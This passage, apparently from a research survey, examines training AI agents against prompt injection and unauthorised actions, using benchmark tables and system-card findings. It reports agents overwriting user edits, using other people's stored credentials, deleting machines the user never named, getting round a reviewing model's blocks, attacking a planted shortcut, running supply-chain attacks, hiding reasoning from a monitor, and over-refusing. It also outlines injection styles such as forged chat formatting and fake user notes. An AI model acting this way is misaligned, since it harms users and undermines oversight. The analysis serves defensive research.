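**Activation consistency training** works on the model's internal activations instead of its output. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, adapted it to prompt injection from earlier work on jailbreaks. They take a prompt with and without an injection and find the tokens that both versions share just before the model responds, typically about six tokens of chat formatting. Training minimises

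Σ ‖h(x′) − h₀(x)‖²

over those tokens and all the model's layers. Here h(x′) is the trained model's activation on the injected prompt, and h₀(x) is the original model's activation on the clean one. A similar term for harmless prompts helps preserve ordinary behaviour.

This method needs no recorded responses, so the compute it requires does not grow with the length of the model's reasoning, and it does not involve grading that reasoning. Utility stayed close to the original on most of the five models tested. On GPT-OSS-20B, however, one set of static attacks succeeded in 29.6% of cases with this method, compared with 4.4% after training the model to reproduce its clean responses. Shah and colleagues tested only single-turn tasks without tools. In an agent, the injection stays in the context while the agent takes many further actions, and it is unclear whether adjusting a few tokens before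 each response would be enough.

Some of these methods have been compared directly on benign utility in AgentDojo. SecAlign++ is the training recipe behind Meta-SecAlign, and PIPETTE is the only method in the table that uses reinforcement learning.

| Tested by | Agent | Undefended | Alternative method | Testers' own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 40.21% | Meta-SecAlign, 29.90% | PIPETTE, 41.24% |
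| He and colleagues | Qwen3.6-27B | 93.81% | SecOPD, 84.54% | PIPETTE, 92.78% |
| Dhouib and colleagues | Gemma-4-12B | 84.5% | SecAlign++, 77.3% | RAISED, 83.5% |

In each comparison, the researchers running the test found that their own method preserved more utility. The test setup can also change the result considerably. RETA, by the same researchers as PIPETTE, reports 48.5% for the undefended Llama and 46.4% for Meta-SecAlign, a loss of two tasks instead of ten.

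A defense's effect on usefulness also depends on the type of task. On AgentDyn, where every task depends on helpful instructions from a third party, SecAlign++ reduced Gemma's benign utility from 61.7% to 45.6%, while RAISED reduced it only to 60.0%. On WorkBench, a test of office tasks without attacks, SecAlign++ scored higher than both RAISED and the undefended model, so a developer who tested only on WorkBench would miss the over-refusal.

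Nobody has compared RAISED with reinforcement learning on the same agent and attacks. Reinforcement learning can correct mistakes that the original agent makes on clean tasks, if the reward detects them. Methods that copy clean behaviour work only if that behaviour is acceptable. If an agent already deletes files it was only asked to inspect, training it to act as it would without an injection will not stop it.

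## Unauthorised file and API actions without an attacker

Training against injections may do nothing to stop an agent from deleting files that the user only asked it to inspect. When a task contains no injection, the grader has no attacker's goal to check for, so the reward depends only on whether the agent finishes the task. Such a reward can teach the agent to take actions the user did not authorise.

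### When overreach passes the test

Suppose a coding agent earns a reward of 1 if a program passes its tests at the end of the rollout, and 0 otherwise. While the agent works, the user edits one of the same files in a way that conflicts with the agent's solution. The agent can work around the edit, which is difficult, or overwrite it, which is easy. The table shows an invented group of eight rollouts.

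| What the agent does | Rollouts | Rollouts that pass | Average advantage, tests only | Average advantage, gated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works around the user's edit | 4 | 1 | −0.50 | +0.38 |
| Overwrites the user's edit | 4 | 3 | +0.50 | −0.38 |

If reward comes only from the tests, training makes the agent overwrite the user's edit more often, because overwriting it passes the tests more often. The gated reward makes overwriting less common, but only if the grader checks whether the edit is still in the file. Clean tasks therefore need a definition of V that doesn't depend on an attacker.

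Some tasks are impossible with the access the user has granted. Suppose the agent needs data from a server but has no login for it. In seven of eight rollouts, it stops and reports the problem. In the eighth, it finds someone else's stored credentials, uses them and passes the tests. If the only reward is for passing the tests, the agent can earn it only by exceeding its access, so the eighth rollout gets an advantage of +2.65 and the seven honest reports get −0.38 each.

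The gated reward gives all eight rollouts 0, so the agent learns nothing from them. An additive penalty with λ = 2 discourages using the borrowed credentials, but with λ = 0.5 the eighth rollout still gets the highest reward. It is better to count an accurate report of the obstacle as completing the task. The seven reports then earn 1 under the gated reward, and the eighth rollout has an advantage of −2.65. The grader must be able to confirm that the task was impossible, or the agent could learn to report obstacles that don't exist.

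The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines cheating as pursuing a goal by unintended or unauthorised means. In July 2026 it reported that every model it had tested for this behaviour attempted to cheat. The models often did not reason about it in their chain of thought and did not reliably admit it when asked. This is what one would expect from training that rewards only the result, although AISI's finding does not establish that task rewards caused the cheating.

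### Protecting the user's edits in Codex

An ordinary request to clean a folder or reset a branch (a separate line of work in a code repository) can lead a coding agent such as OpenAI's Codex to run commands that destroy data. The *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), a safety report OpenAI published with the model, states that Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits that a user had made during the rollout.

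OpenAI therefore added a simulated user to reinforcement learning. The simulated user made conflicting edits while the agent worked, and the agent received a positive reward if it did not revert them.

OpenAI calls this positive reinforcement, but under GRPO a bonus for leaving the edits alone can be equivalent to a penalty for reverting them. If the developer adds a bonus b to the task reward,

R = U + b(1 − V) = b + U − bV

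Every rollout's reward includes the constant b, so b cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's average, leaving the additive penalty with λ = b. OpenAI does not say how large its bonus is or how it combines with the task reward. If the bonus were less than 1, a rollout that finished the task by overwriting the user's work would still earn more than one that protected the work but left the task unfinished.

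OpenAI repeated the training for GPT-5.2-Codex (*Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card*, 2025). The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the same training, along with new prompting in Codex's command-line program that is meant to make the model clear up conflicting edits with the user before it proceeds.

An agent that never reverts anything would do well under this reward, but users sometimes want the agent to undo its own changes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes training in which the agent, after a long rollout, had to revert its own changes while protecting the simulated user's work.

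### What the destructive-action scores measure

OpenAI introduced a test of destructive actions with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to measure whether a model preserves a user's changes. The scores below, where higher is better, come from the system cards for GPT-5.5 (April 2026) and GPT-5.6 (July 2026). The *GPT-5.6 System Card* covers three models: Sol, the most capable, and the cheaper Terra and Luna.

| Model | System card | Avoids destructive actions | Avoids them and completes the task |
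|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | April 2026 | 0.76 | Not given |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | April 2026 | 0.88 | Not given |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | April 2026 | 0.86 | Not given |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 0.90 | Not given |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | July 2026 | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | July 2026 | 0.73 | 0.32 |

Apart from a small dip with GPT-5.4 Thinking, the scores rose until GPT-5.5 and then fell. A change in prompting may explain part of the fall. OpenAI had tested and deployed earlier models with extra instructions to be careful, but it trained GPT-5.6 to avoid overwriting data even without those instructions. It also wanted the new models to be more autonomous.

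Like utility under attack, the last column matters because an avoidance score alone does not show whether the agent completed the task. GPT-5.5 and Sol completed it in only about half of the runs in which they left the user's data alone. The tasks are difficult, so this is not evidence of over-refusal.

A high avoidance score was also a poor predictor of performance on clean-up tasks. OpenAI tested four models on long rollouts in which they had to undo their own work and keep the user's. GPT-5.3-Codex, with an avoidance score of 0.88, scored 0.08 for preserving the user's work and 0.01 for perfect reversion. GPT-5.5 scored 0.57 and 0.52. The earlier training may have taught models to leave unfamiliar edits alone without teaching them to keep track of which edits were theirs.

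### Executing, refusing or asking first

Sha and colleagues, whose multiplied reward appeared earlier, label each user request and each tool as benign, malicious or sensitive. A sensitive request is innocent but risky, such as an administrator's request to delete temporary files. The label determines what the agent must do to earn the reward.

| Situation | Rewarded behaviour |
|---|---|
| Benign request, with a benign or sensitive tool | Call the tool without asking |
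| Malicious request | Refuse and call no tool |
| Sensitive request | Ask the user, then follow the answer |
| Malicious tool result | Warn the user, then follow the answer |

They used a large DeepSeek model to generate 20,000 user requests and 5,000 tool outputs, and trained the agent in a sandbox that simulates the tools. When the agent asks for confirmation, the sandbox answers "yes" or "no" at random. For a sensitive request, leaving out the formatting terms, the reward is

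R = 1 if C and [(y = 1 and A) or (y = 0 and not A)], otherwise 0

Here C means that the agent asked for confirmation, y is 1 if the simulated user approved, and A means that the agent carried out the sensitive action. An agent gets no reward if it acts without asking, or if it asks and then ignores the answer.

The reward for handling a malicious tool result has the same form, which is harder to justify in this case. Suppose an email tells the agent to forward the user's tax documents, and the agent warns the user. If the sandbox happens to return "yes", the agent earns its reward by forwarding the documents. If it returns "no", the agent earns the reward by not forwarding them, even if it never writes the summary the user asked for, because the formula has no term for completing the original task.

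For malicious requests, Sha and colleagues first penalised any output containing the tag that marks a tool call. The model learned to avoid the penalty by leaving out the tag, but it still tried to invoke the tools. They then trained a classifier to recognise refusals, and gave the reward only if the output contained no tag and the classifier detected a refusal.

### Whether the trained agents stayed useful

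Sha and colleagues conclude that their training improves security without significantly reducing general performance. They tested models with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters, training each size on threats from users alone and on threats from both users and tools. The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) is a public test of whether a model calls functions correctly, and BFCL-Live is a second set of its tasks. Lower scores are better for InjecAgent, and higher scores are better for the other three columns.

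| Model | Training | InjecAgent ASR | BFCL | BFCL-Live | Their own utility test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | None | 36.8 | 95.3 | 75.2 | 56.0 |
| 7B | User threats | 26.7 | 84.3 | 54.7 | 97.0 |
| 7B | User and tool threats | 28.3 | 91.3 | 54.7 | 92.5 |
| 14B | None | 12.4 | 95.5 | 74.8 | 75.0 |
| 14B | User threats | 51.4 | 68.5 | 32.2 | 92.5 |
| 14B | User and tool threats | 3.0 | 67.3 | 42.2 | 94.6 |

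The public benchmarks do not support Sha and colleagues' conclusion that the loss of utility is small. As an example, they cite the fully trained 7B model, whose BFCL score fell by 4 points. But the same model lost 20.5 points on BFCL-Live, and the 14B model lost 28.2 points on BFCL and 32.6 on BFCL-Live. Scores improved only on their own utility test.

The reward for benign requests may explain the difference. An agent can earn the full reward with a well-formed tool call and no request for confirmation, even if it chose the wrong function or supplied the wrong details. The reward therefore encourages the agent to act but doesn't preserve its accuracy, which BFCL measures.

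The security results are also uneven. Training the 14B model on user threats alone raised ASR on InjecAgent from 12.4% to 51.4%. The agent may have learned to look for danger in the user's request and to act without hesitation once the request seemed benign. But this explanation does not predict the result on a stronger version of the same attacks, where ASR fell from 43.6% to 34.2%. With only one result for each condition, it is hard to conclude more.

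Adding tool threats to the training reduced the 14B model's ASR on InjecAgent to 3.0%, but made the model less safe on a benchmark of risky user requests. Training on user threats alone had raised its safety score on that benchmark from 31.9 to 88.8, but the score was only 43.5 when the training covered both kinds of threat. The 7B model's score also fell, from 69.9 to 50.1, and its ASR on the basic InjecAgent attacks did not improve.

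On both benchmarks, Sha and colleagues counted asking for confirmation as a success for the agent. Asking is often sensible before a risky action, but an ASR of 3.0% does not show how often the agent recognised that it should ignore the injection and how often it left the decision to the user. An agent that asked every time would be scored as perfectly secure. In one of its GPT-5.6 evaluations, OpenAI instead classifies asking for permission as task avoidance if the request is already clear and no policy requires confirmation.

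### How GPT-5.6 exceeded the user's intent

Despite several rounds of training on user edits, overreach increased in OpenAI's next release. Before releasing GPT-5.6 in July 2026, the company estimated how the model would behave as a coding agent. It had GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol continue from the same opening parts of real coding sessions by its staff, while another model simulated the tools. A monitor rated any misaligned behaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval or disabling a monitoring system.

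Sol took level 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5, although OpenAI describes the absolute rates as low. The simulation was fairly realistic. When OpenAI showed a model pairs of real and simulated sessions and asked it to pick the real one, it picked the simulated one 42% of the time. Random guessing would give 50%. OpenAI also saw increases of similar size when it monitored its staff's actual use of the model.

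In one session, the user allowed the agent to delete three named virtual machines. The agent couldn't find those names, so it chose three other machines without asking, stopped the processes running on them and removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work might have been lost. In another session, the user asked the agent to keep a job running on a remote machine. When the job could not read its files, the agent searched for stored credentials, copied them to the remote machine and restarted the job.

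In both cases the user had approved the goal but not how the agent pursued it. OpenAI attributes such behaviour to eagerness to finish and to a permissive reading of instructions, in which the model treats anything the user hasn't clearly prohibited as allowed. A grader that checks only a list of forbidden calls would reward that reading. To penalise the deletion of the wrong machines, the grader would have to compare the machines the agent deleted with the ones the user named.

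OpenAI suspects that the increase comes partly from Sol's greater persistence at its highest reasoning settings, which OpenAI staff use widely. It has also seen stronger effects when the system prompt emphasises persistence. It has not reported an experiment that varies persistence in training, so the cause remains uncertain. If persistence is partly responsible, the problem will be difficult to fix without making the model less useful, because persistence also helps an agent finish long tasks.

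### Deleted home directories

Within days of the release, users reported that Codex had deleted their files. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI, quoted in Willison (2026), said the company had investigated a handful of reports and found that the deletions happened most often when users had given Codex full access to the computer, with no sandbox and no second model reviewing its commands. Codex tried to create a temporary directory by changing the setting that holds the location of the user's home directory, then mistakenly deleted the home directory itself.

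The Decoder reports that OpenAI responded by updating its documentation, steering users towards safer permission modes and adding further safeguards. OpenAI considers the problem extremely rare but says it should not happen even with full access.

Sottiaux called the deletions an honest mistake, and they differ from the virtual machine case, where the agent knowingly substituted other targets. Intent makes no difference to the reward, because no one had approved the deletion. But a training environment can easily fail to detect this kind of mistake. If the simulated home directory is empty, the tests still pass after the agent deletes it, and the rollout earns as much reward as a careful one. A check on the final state would catch the error only if the directory had contained files that should still be there.

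### GPT-6 Astra and the limits of its task

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) says the model's training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions when they arise across a range of tasks. OpenAI does not give the size of the penalty or describe the grader. It compared Astra with Sol in several new tests, without the released product's additional safeguards.

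| Test | Behaviour counted as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reviewing model has blocked a command | Trying to get round the block | 5% | 0% |
| The environment has refused access or given a warning | Looking for another way to do it | 64% | 19% |
| A very hard hacking exercise with a planted shortcut | Attacking the shortcut | 55.4% | 0% |
| Workplace tasks, no confirmation policy | Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 3.4% |
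| Workplace tasks, with a confirmation policy | Any misaligned outcome | 8.0% | 3.0% |

OpenAI built the first two tests after Astra had finished training, so Astra could not have learned them directly. In most of its failures on the first test, Sol tried a similar command again after the reviewing model had told it not to. In 0.3% of rollouts, Sol exploited a gap in the reviewer's setup.

The hacking exercise most resembles the impossible task with the borrowed credentials. OpenAI took some of the hardest problems from a security benchmark and hid a second copy of the answer in the surrounding test infrastructure, where an agent could reach it only through a substantial attack. It designed the exercise after its agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a security evaluation in July. Astra never attacked the infrastructure, and it solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3% of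 rollouts. In nearly all the others it accepted failure, which a reward based only on the answer would discourage. OpenAI did not train Astra on planted shortcuts of this kind, so the result is some evidence that the penalties generalise. However, OpenAI warns that an attack rate of zero on two planted services does not establish that Astra respects every boundary.

The workplace tasks cover email, messaging, sales and other office software. They contain ambiguous instructions and similar-looking resources, but each can be completed safely. The confirmation policy tells the agent when to get the user's approval, for example before a purchase. It reduced Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4% and Astra's from 6.8% to 4.3%, so Sol depended on the policy much more than Astra did. The policy did not reduce Astra's rate of leaking data, which was 4.3% without it and 4.5% with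 it. The comparison does not include the share of tasks that each model completed, so Astra may have been safer partly because it did less.

OpenAI also repeated its simulation of internal coding work, in which Astra received about 53% fewer flags at level 3 or above than Sol. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports 34 flags for Astra and 73 for Sol in 54,218 tasks, or roughly 6 and 13 in every 10,000. However, Gooding notes that Astra received more flags than Sol for searching for credentials, and OpenAI found that Astra still sometimes used privileged access without clear approval or gave automated processes broader permissions than they needed.

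These counts may overstate the improvement. The monitor judges behaviour by reading the model's chain of thought, and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. Some of the drop in flags could come from actions the monitor missed. The tests in the table are better evidence where OpenAI could determine the outcome from the agent's actions.

### Tests by the UK AI Security Institute

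An agent can respect a limit on its actions only if it can work out what the limit is. In a security exercise that AISI ran in the summer of 2026, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, with no attacker involved. Some of the actions affected real people and organisations. OpenAI says two of the 19 involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involved models from another developer.

AISI had told the agents which simulated networks to attack and named several systems as out of scope. It had also given them live internet access to download tools. It intended the agents to attack only the simulated networks, but the instructions did not specify the limits on internet use. A grader needs such limits too, because if the developer hasn't decided whether an action is authorised, V has no correct value and training will reinforce whatever the grader happens to accept.

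AISI ran its next test entirely in simulation. On 28 September, it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks compromise software in order to reach the people who rely on it.

This is the reverse of OpenAI's own results, in which Astra overreached less than Sol in every test in the table. The difference may partly reflect ability, since Astra is much better at hacking and may get further with attacks that Sol would attempt and fail. Comparing attempted with completed attacks would help to distinguish greater ability from a greater tendency to try. But an agent that completes an unauthorised attack does more harm than one that fails, whatever the reason, and a penalty that was enough for Sol's abilities may not be for Astra's.

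## Performance against new injection styles

Suppose the email agent has learned in training to ignore messages that falsely claim the summary is already finished. Its attack success rate (ASR) on more messages of that kind says little about how it will handle anything else. A developer can test it against unfamiliar injections in four ways, listed here in rising order of difficulty:

1. New wording: the message makes the same claim in different words.
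2. New tasks and tools: the same claim appears in a code repository or a bank statement, and asks for something other than tax documents.
3. New strategies: the message makes no such claim and instead poses as workflow metadata or a note from the user.
4. An adaptive attacker: someone watches what the agent does with each message and keeps rewriting it until one works.

Published tests usually change several of these things at once, so a result at one level often includes some of the levels below it.

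### New wording

Two of AgentDojo's static attacks give the same crude command, to ignore all earlier instructions, in different words. He et al. tested both, along with three other styles, on 420 task pairs. The table shows ASR for Qwen3-4B with no defence, with three defences that don't change the model's weights, and after training with PIPETTE.

| Injection style | No defence | Markers around tool results | User's request repeated | PromptGuard classifier | PIPETTE |
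|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command to ignore instructions, first wording | 25.24% | 17.38% | 10.95% | 0.00% | 0.24% |
| Command to ignore instructions, second wording | 25.71% | 18.10% | 13.10% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Message posing as the user | 27.38% | 29.05% | 18.57% | 20.00% | 0.24% |
| Message posing as the user, with tool names | 41.90% | 35.48% | 25.48% | 31.19% | 0.48% |
| Forged chat formatting | 46.19% | 45.71% | 17.38% | 0.24% | 1.43% |

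The first two rows are nearly identical in every column, so rewording the command made almost no difference, even to weak defences. Results differ more in the lower rows, where the attack strategy changes. PromptGuard stopped every direct command but missed many messages made to look like the user's. Putting markers around tool results helped somewhat against commands but hardly at all against forged formatting.

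Both direct commands also failed every time against Qwen3.6-27B with no defence, while the other three styles succeeded in 27% to 33% of cases. A developer who tested that model only with commands would conclude that it needed no security training.

Mou and colleagues held the injection strategy fixed and found that injections worked more often when the agent encountered them early in a task and when they appeared near the end of a tool result. Injections in free-form text also succeeded more often than those in structured formats such as JSON. An agent trained on injections that always appear in the same place could therefore remain vulnerable to injections elsewhere, and tests that change only the wording would miss this.

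### New tasks and tools

He and colleagues trained PIPETTE's agents only on AgentDyn, whose tasks involve shopping, GitHub and daily life, and tested them on AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench. No user task or injection task from either test benchmark appeared in training. They also excluded from the test the weaker AgentDojo attacks they had used to teach the agents their output format. The next table gives averages over the five static attacks on AgentDojo.

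| Agent | ASR before | ASR after | Utility under attack before | Utility under attack after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 33.29% | 0.48% | 44.48% | 57.86% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 13.48% | 0.43% | 33.05% | 39.05% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 17.71% | 0.48% | 78.95% | 81.19% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.29% | 2.24% | 25.00% | 24.19% |

On Agent Security Bench, the average attack success rate fell with training from 6.25% to 0.50% for Llama, from 21.35% to 0.55% for Qwen3.6-27B and from 22.30% to 1.75% for GPT-OSS-20B. For Qwen3-4B, it was 0.70% after training. These results are weaker evidence than they seem because Bhagwatkar and colleagues found faults in the benchmark.

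The AgentDojo results are good evidence that the training carries over to new tasks, but weaker evidence about new tools. AgentDyn extends AgentDojo, and the two share general-purpose tools for email, calendars, banking and files. Some of their injection tasks also have similar goals, such as transferring money to the attacker's account. An agent that had learned to avoid unexpected transfers would do well on both.

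Static attacks on AgentDojo also no longer separate good defences from poor ones. SecOPD's version of Qwen3.6-27B had an average ASR of 0.52%, compared with 0.48% for PIPETTE's, a difference of about one run in 2,100. Meta-SecAlign, which was trained only on a fixed template, had an ASR of 0.81% on Llama.

*SecPO* provides a harder test of transfer. Its agent trained on single-turn requests with no tools, using preference pairs instead of a reward. The test used 1,838 cases from DTaP-Bench, a benchmark of agent tasks in areas such as medicine, coding and web browsing, with strong injections written in advance. Qwen3.6-27B had an ASR of 50.8% with no defence, 45.9% with Meta-SecAlign and 7.6% with SecPO. Both methods drew their examples from the same ordinary instruction data, but SecPO used a different loss function and injections that had been optimised until they were hard to resist. The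 gap between the two was much smaller on AgentDojo's easier static attacks, where Meta-SecAlign had an ASR of 2.2% and SecPO 0.0%.

### New strategies

The style of an injection has a large effect on models without special training. Mou and colleagues wrote similar injection tasks in six styles and measured how far each model carried them out. GPT-5 scored 1.18% when the injection was a plain command and 59.14% when it was disguised as a note from the user and included a suggested tool call. Gemini-3.1-Pro scored 3.53% on the plain command and 63.20% when the injection was written as an unmet requirement of the task.

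To find out whether training on some strategies helps with others, Mou and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on three of the six and tested it on the other three: a forged conversation, a false rule for judging success, and the note with a suggested tool call. They used supervised fine-tuning on successful runs without attacks, followed by GRPO with the additive penalty. They compared the result with the original model, a model trained the same way but without attacks, and one trained on all six strategies.

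| Training of Qwen3-8B | User-task score under attack | Injection-task score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.57% | 37.19% |
| Tasks without attacks | 71.98% | 28.75% |
| Three other strategies | 73.31% | 26.92% |
| All six strategies | 74.59% | 25.45% |

The last column, which Mou and colleagues call an attack success rate, is the average share of the injection task's conditions that held at the end of the run, so 26.92% does not mean that 27% of attacks succeeded. The middle column measures the user's task in the same way, with the injection present.

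Training on three injection strategies lowered the injection-task score by 10.27 points on the three strategies left out of training. Training without any attacks lowered it by 8.44 points, so the attacks and the penalty together account for only 1.83 points. Perhaps an agent that is better at its task is harder to distract. Adding the three left-out strategies to training lowered the score by another 1.47 points, so the agent trained on three strategies did almost as well as the one trained on all six.

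Mou and colleagues take this as evidence that the training transfers to unseen strategies and that the agent did not just memorise the ones it trained on. The results fit that explanation, but they would also fit if the attacks had taught the agent little about any strategy, seen or unseen. The held-out strategies also overlap with the training ones. The forged conversation and the note with a tool call both open much like one of the training strategies, with a message that claims to come from the user and to need dealing with first.

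*SecPO* reports more encouraging results on some unusual attacks. In 481 of the DTaP-Bench cases, the injection is close in meaning to the user's request, as when a user asks for a diagnosis and the injection asks for a plausible but wrong one. ASR on these cases was 58.8% for the undefended model, 55.1% for Meta-SecAlign and 12.3% for SecPO. In another 123 cases, the attacker planted injections in at least two tool results, and ASR fell from 51.2% to 3.3%.

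SecPO's agent resisted instructions written on images, although it was trained only on text. The attacker rewrote the instructions up to 1,600 times for each of three goals and never succeeded. Against the undefended model, the same attack succeeded 80% to 100% of the time, depending on the goal. This surprising result suggests that the agent learned something about where instructions come from, not just how to spot suspicious phrases. However, the test covers only one attack method, and the same agent still followed some ordinary text injections.

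### Adaptive attackers

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of these defences had reported ASRs near zero, generally against fixed attacks or weak adaptive ones. The researchers used gradient-based optimisation, reinforcement learning, automated search and human testers, and tailored the attack to each defence. They broke most of the defences more than 90% of the time. They argue, as security researchers have long argued about other systems, that attackers choose a method after seeing the defence, so testing a defence only against older attacks reveals little about its security.

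An attacker can be "adaptive" by revising an injection after watching it fail, or by knowing how the defence works and designing the attack around it. Tests often include only the first ability.

He et al. ran TAP and the genetic search, the two adaptive attacks described earlier, on 40 AgentDojo task pairs. TAP had up to 250 attempts on each pair, and the genetic search had up to 248. One model with 4 billion parameters wrote the injections. Another read the agent's tool calls and their results and scored how close each failed attempt had come to succeeding. The first model used those scores to write new injections. AgentDojo's code checked whether each attempt had succeeded, and the search stopped at the first success.

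| Agent | Defence | ASR, TAP | ASR, genetic search | Utility under genetic search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 7.5% | 17.5% | 32.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Meta-SecAlign | 2.5% | 12.5% | 17.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PIPETTE | 0.0% | 2.5% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | None | 40.0% | 70.0% | 97.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | SecOPD | 15.0% | 30.0% | 92.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | PIPETTE | 2.5% | 5.0% | 90.0% |
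| GPT-OSS-20B | Built-in instruction hierarchy | 50.0% | 92.5% | 85.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | PIPETTE | 5.0% | 10.0% | 82.5% |

SecOPD and PIPETTE performed almost equally under static attacks, but the genetic search hijacked SecOPD's agent on 12 of the 40 tasks and PIPETTE's on only 2. SecOPD's utility of 92.5% includes runs in which the attack also succeeded.

These rates are rough because they come from only 40 tasks. If the tasks were a random sample, 2 successes out of 40 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.6% to 17%. But they were not chosen at random, since static attacks had already succeeded on all of them against the undefended Qwen3-4B. The selection also favoured tasks that the agent had completed while under attack. This probably helps explain why GPT-OSS-20B has a utility of 85% here, compared with an average of 25% over the 420 pairs.

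He and colleagues assume in their threat model that the attacker knows the defence, but neither of the searches they ran received any instructions specific to PIPETTE. An attacker who knew that PIPETTE's agent accepts data from tool results, but not new goals, might supply false data instead of a command, for example by changing the account number on a genuine bill.

RETA, the earlier method from the same researchers, has reported average ASRs of 2.92% and 3.75% over six attacks. These averages are hard to compare with the table because an attacker would not choose among the six at random. An agent that resisted five attacks completely but fell to the sixth 17.5% of the time would also average 2.92%.

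*SecPO* reports a tougher adaptive test on AgentDojo, using the genetic search from *The Attacker Moves Second* with its original settings. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the injections and had up to 800 attempts at each of 80 cases. It succeeded in 81.3% of cases against the undefended Qwen3.6-27B and in 8.8% (7 cases) against SecPO's agent. Successful attacks on SecPO's agent took 227 attempts and cost $34.90 on average.

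Nobody has yet tested PIPETTE and SecPO against the same attacker, so PIPETTE's 5% and SecPO's 8.8% on the same base model do not show that PIPETTE is safer. SecPO faced a much stronger attacker with more than three times as many attempts, although its setup also helped by repeating the user's request after each tool result.

### One defence, two very different scores

Under adaptive attacks, Meta-SecAlign has an attack success rate (ASR) of 12.5% in He and colleagues' table and 94.0% in *SecPO*, published in October 2026. Taken at face value, the first figure describes a fairly good defence and the second a useless one. The next table lists the conditions behind these and several related results.

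| Tested by | Model | Test cases | Attacker | Attempts per case | ASR, no defence | ASR, Meta-SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 40 AgentDojo pairs | Genetic search, 4B model | 248 | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| *SecPO* | Llama-3.1-8B | 1,024 from SEP | Genetic search | 800 | 100.0% | 89.1% |
| *SecPO* | Llama-3.1-8B | 1,024 from SEP | PISmith, trained 4B model | 10 | 98.7% | 95.1% |
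| *SecPO* | Qwen3.6-27B | 1,024 from SEP | PISmith, trained 4B model | 10 | 98.1% | 94.0% |
| *SecPO* | Qwen3.6-27B | 80 from AgentDojo | Genetic search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 800 | 81.3% | 78.8% |

The 12.5% comes from the first row and the 94.0% from the fourth. The two figures are for different models, but model size is not the main reason for the gap. *SecPO* found that PISmith reached an ASR of 95.1% on Llama-3.1-8B, the same small model that He and colleagues tested.

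The type of task matters much more. SEP tests instruction following without tools. Its injections ask for something simple and succeed if the model's reply complies. In AgentDojo, the agent must carry out the attacker's task through tool calls with the right details, which Llama-3.1-8B often can't do. The attacker succeeded against the undefended Llama on only 7 of the 40 AgentDojo pairs, so a defence could have prevented at most seven attacks, and Meta-SecAlign prevented two.

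The attackers also differed in their training. *SecPO* trained a new PISmith attacker against each defended model, using 100 question-answering examples. The attacker had already learned what tended to work before the test began, and ten attempts were enough. The 4-billion-parameter model in He and colleagues' genetic search had no such training and had to start again on every task. The number of attempts alone is therefore a poor measure of an attacker's strength.

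The two sets of results conflict much less when each is compared with its own undefended model. Meta-SecAlign lowered ASR by 5 points in the first row and 4.1 in the fourth. In both, most of the attacks that worked on the undefended model still worked on the defended one. The result was similar for a capable agent using tools (last row), where Meta-SecAlign stopped only two more attacks out of 80. The 12.5% looks reassuring mainly because the undefended agent was so bad at carrying out the attacker's instructions.

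SecOPD's scores vary just as widely. On Qwen3.6-27B, the genetic search had an ASR of 30% in He and colleagues' test and 86.7% on SEP. PISmith's ASR against the same defence on SEP was 9.0%, so a developer who tested only with PISmith would have measured about a tenth of the ASR that the genetic search reached. By contrast, both attackers beat Meta-SecAlign more than 90% of the time on the same model. No single attacker is the strongest against every defence, which is a good reason to report the worst result from several.

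Much of the improvement came from the attacks used in training. When *SecPO* retrained SecOPD's agent on SecPO's optimised injections and changed nothing else, the genetic search's ASR on SEP fell from 86.7% to 34.4%, and ASR on DTaP-Bench fell from 48.4% to 15.5%. Meta-SecAlign also improved on SEP when trained on stronger attacks with its original loss. On Llama, its ASR under the genetic search fell from 89.1% to 29.2%, and changing to SecPO's loss reduced it further, to 12.3%.

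### Frontier models and trained attackers

Developers can now learn almost nothing about the newest commercial models from static attacks. In *Climbing the Hill*, a September 2026 study, Yin and colleagues ran AgentDojo's standard attack against GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra, and it never succeeded. Injections from an untrained Qwen3-4B model also failed every time, even with ten attempts per case. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 on injections from GPT-Red, so these results could have been mistaken for proof that the problem was solved.

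Yin and colleagues then tried to train attackers, but at first this failed as well. PISmith and RL-Hammer both rely on occasional successes, and the untrained attacker had none against Luna or Terra. The resulting ASR was 0.0%, which could be mistaken for robustness to attackers trained with reinforcement learning.

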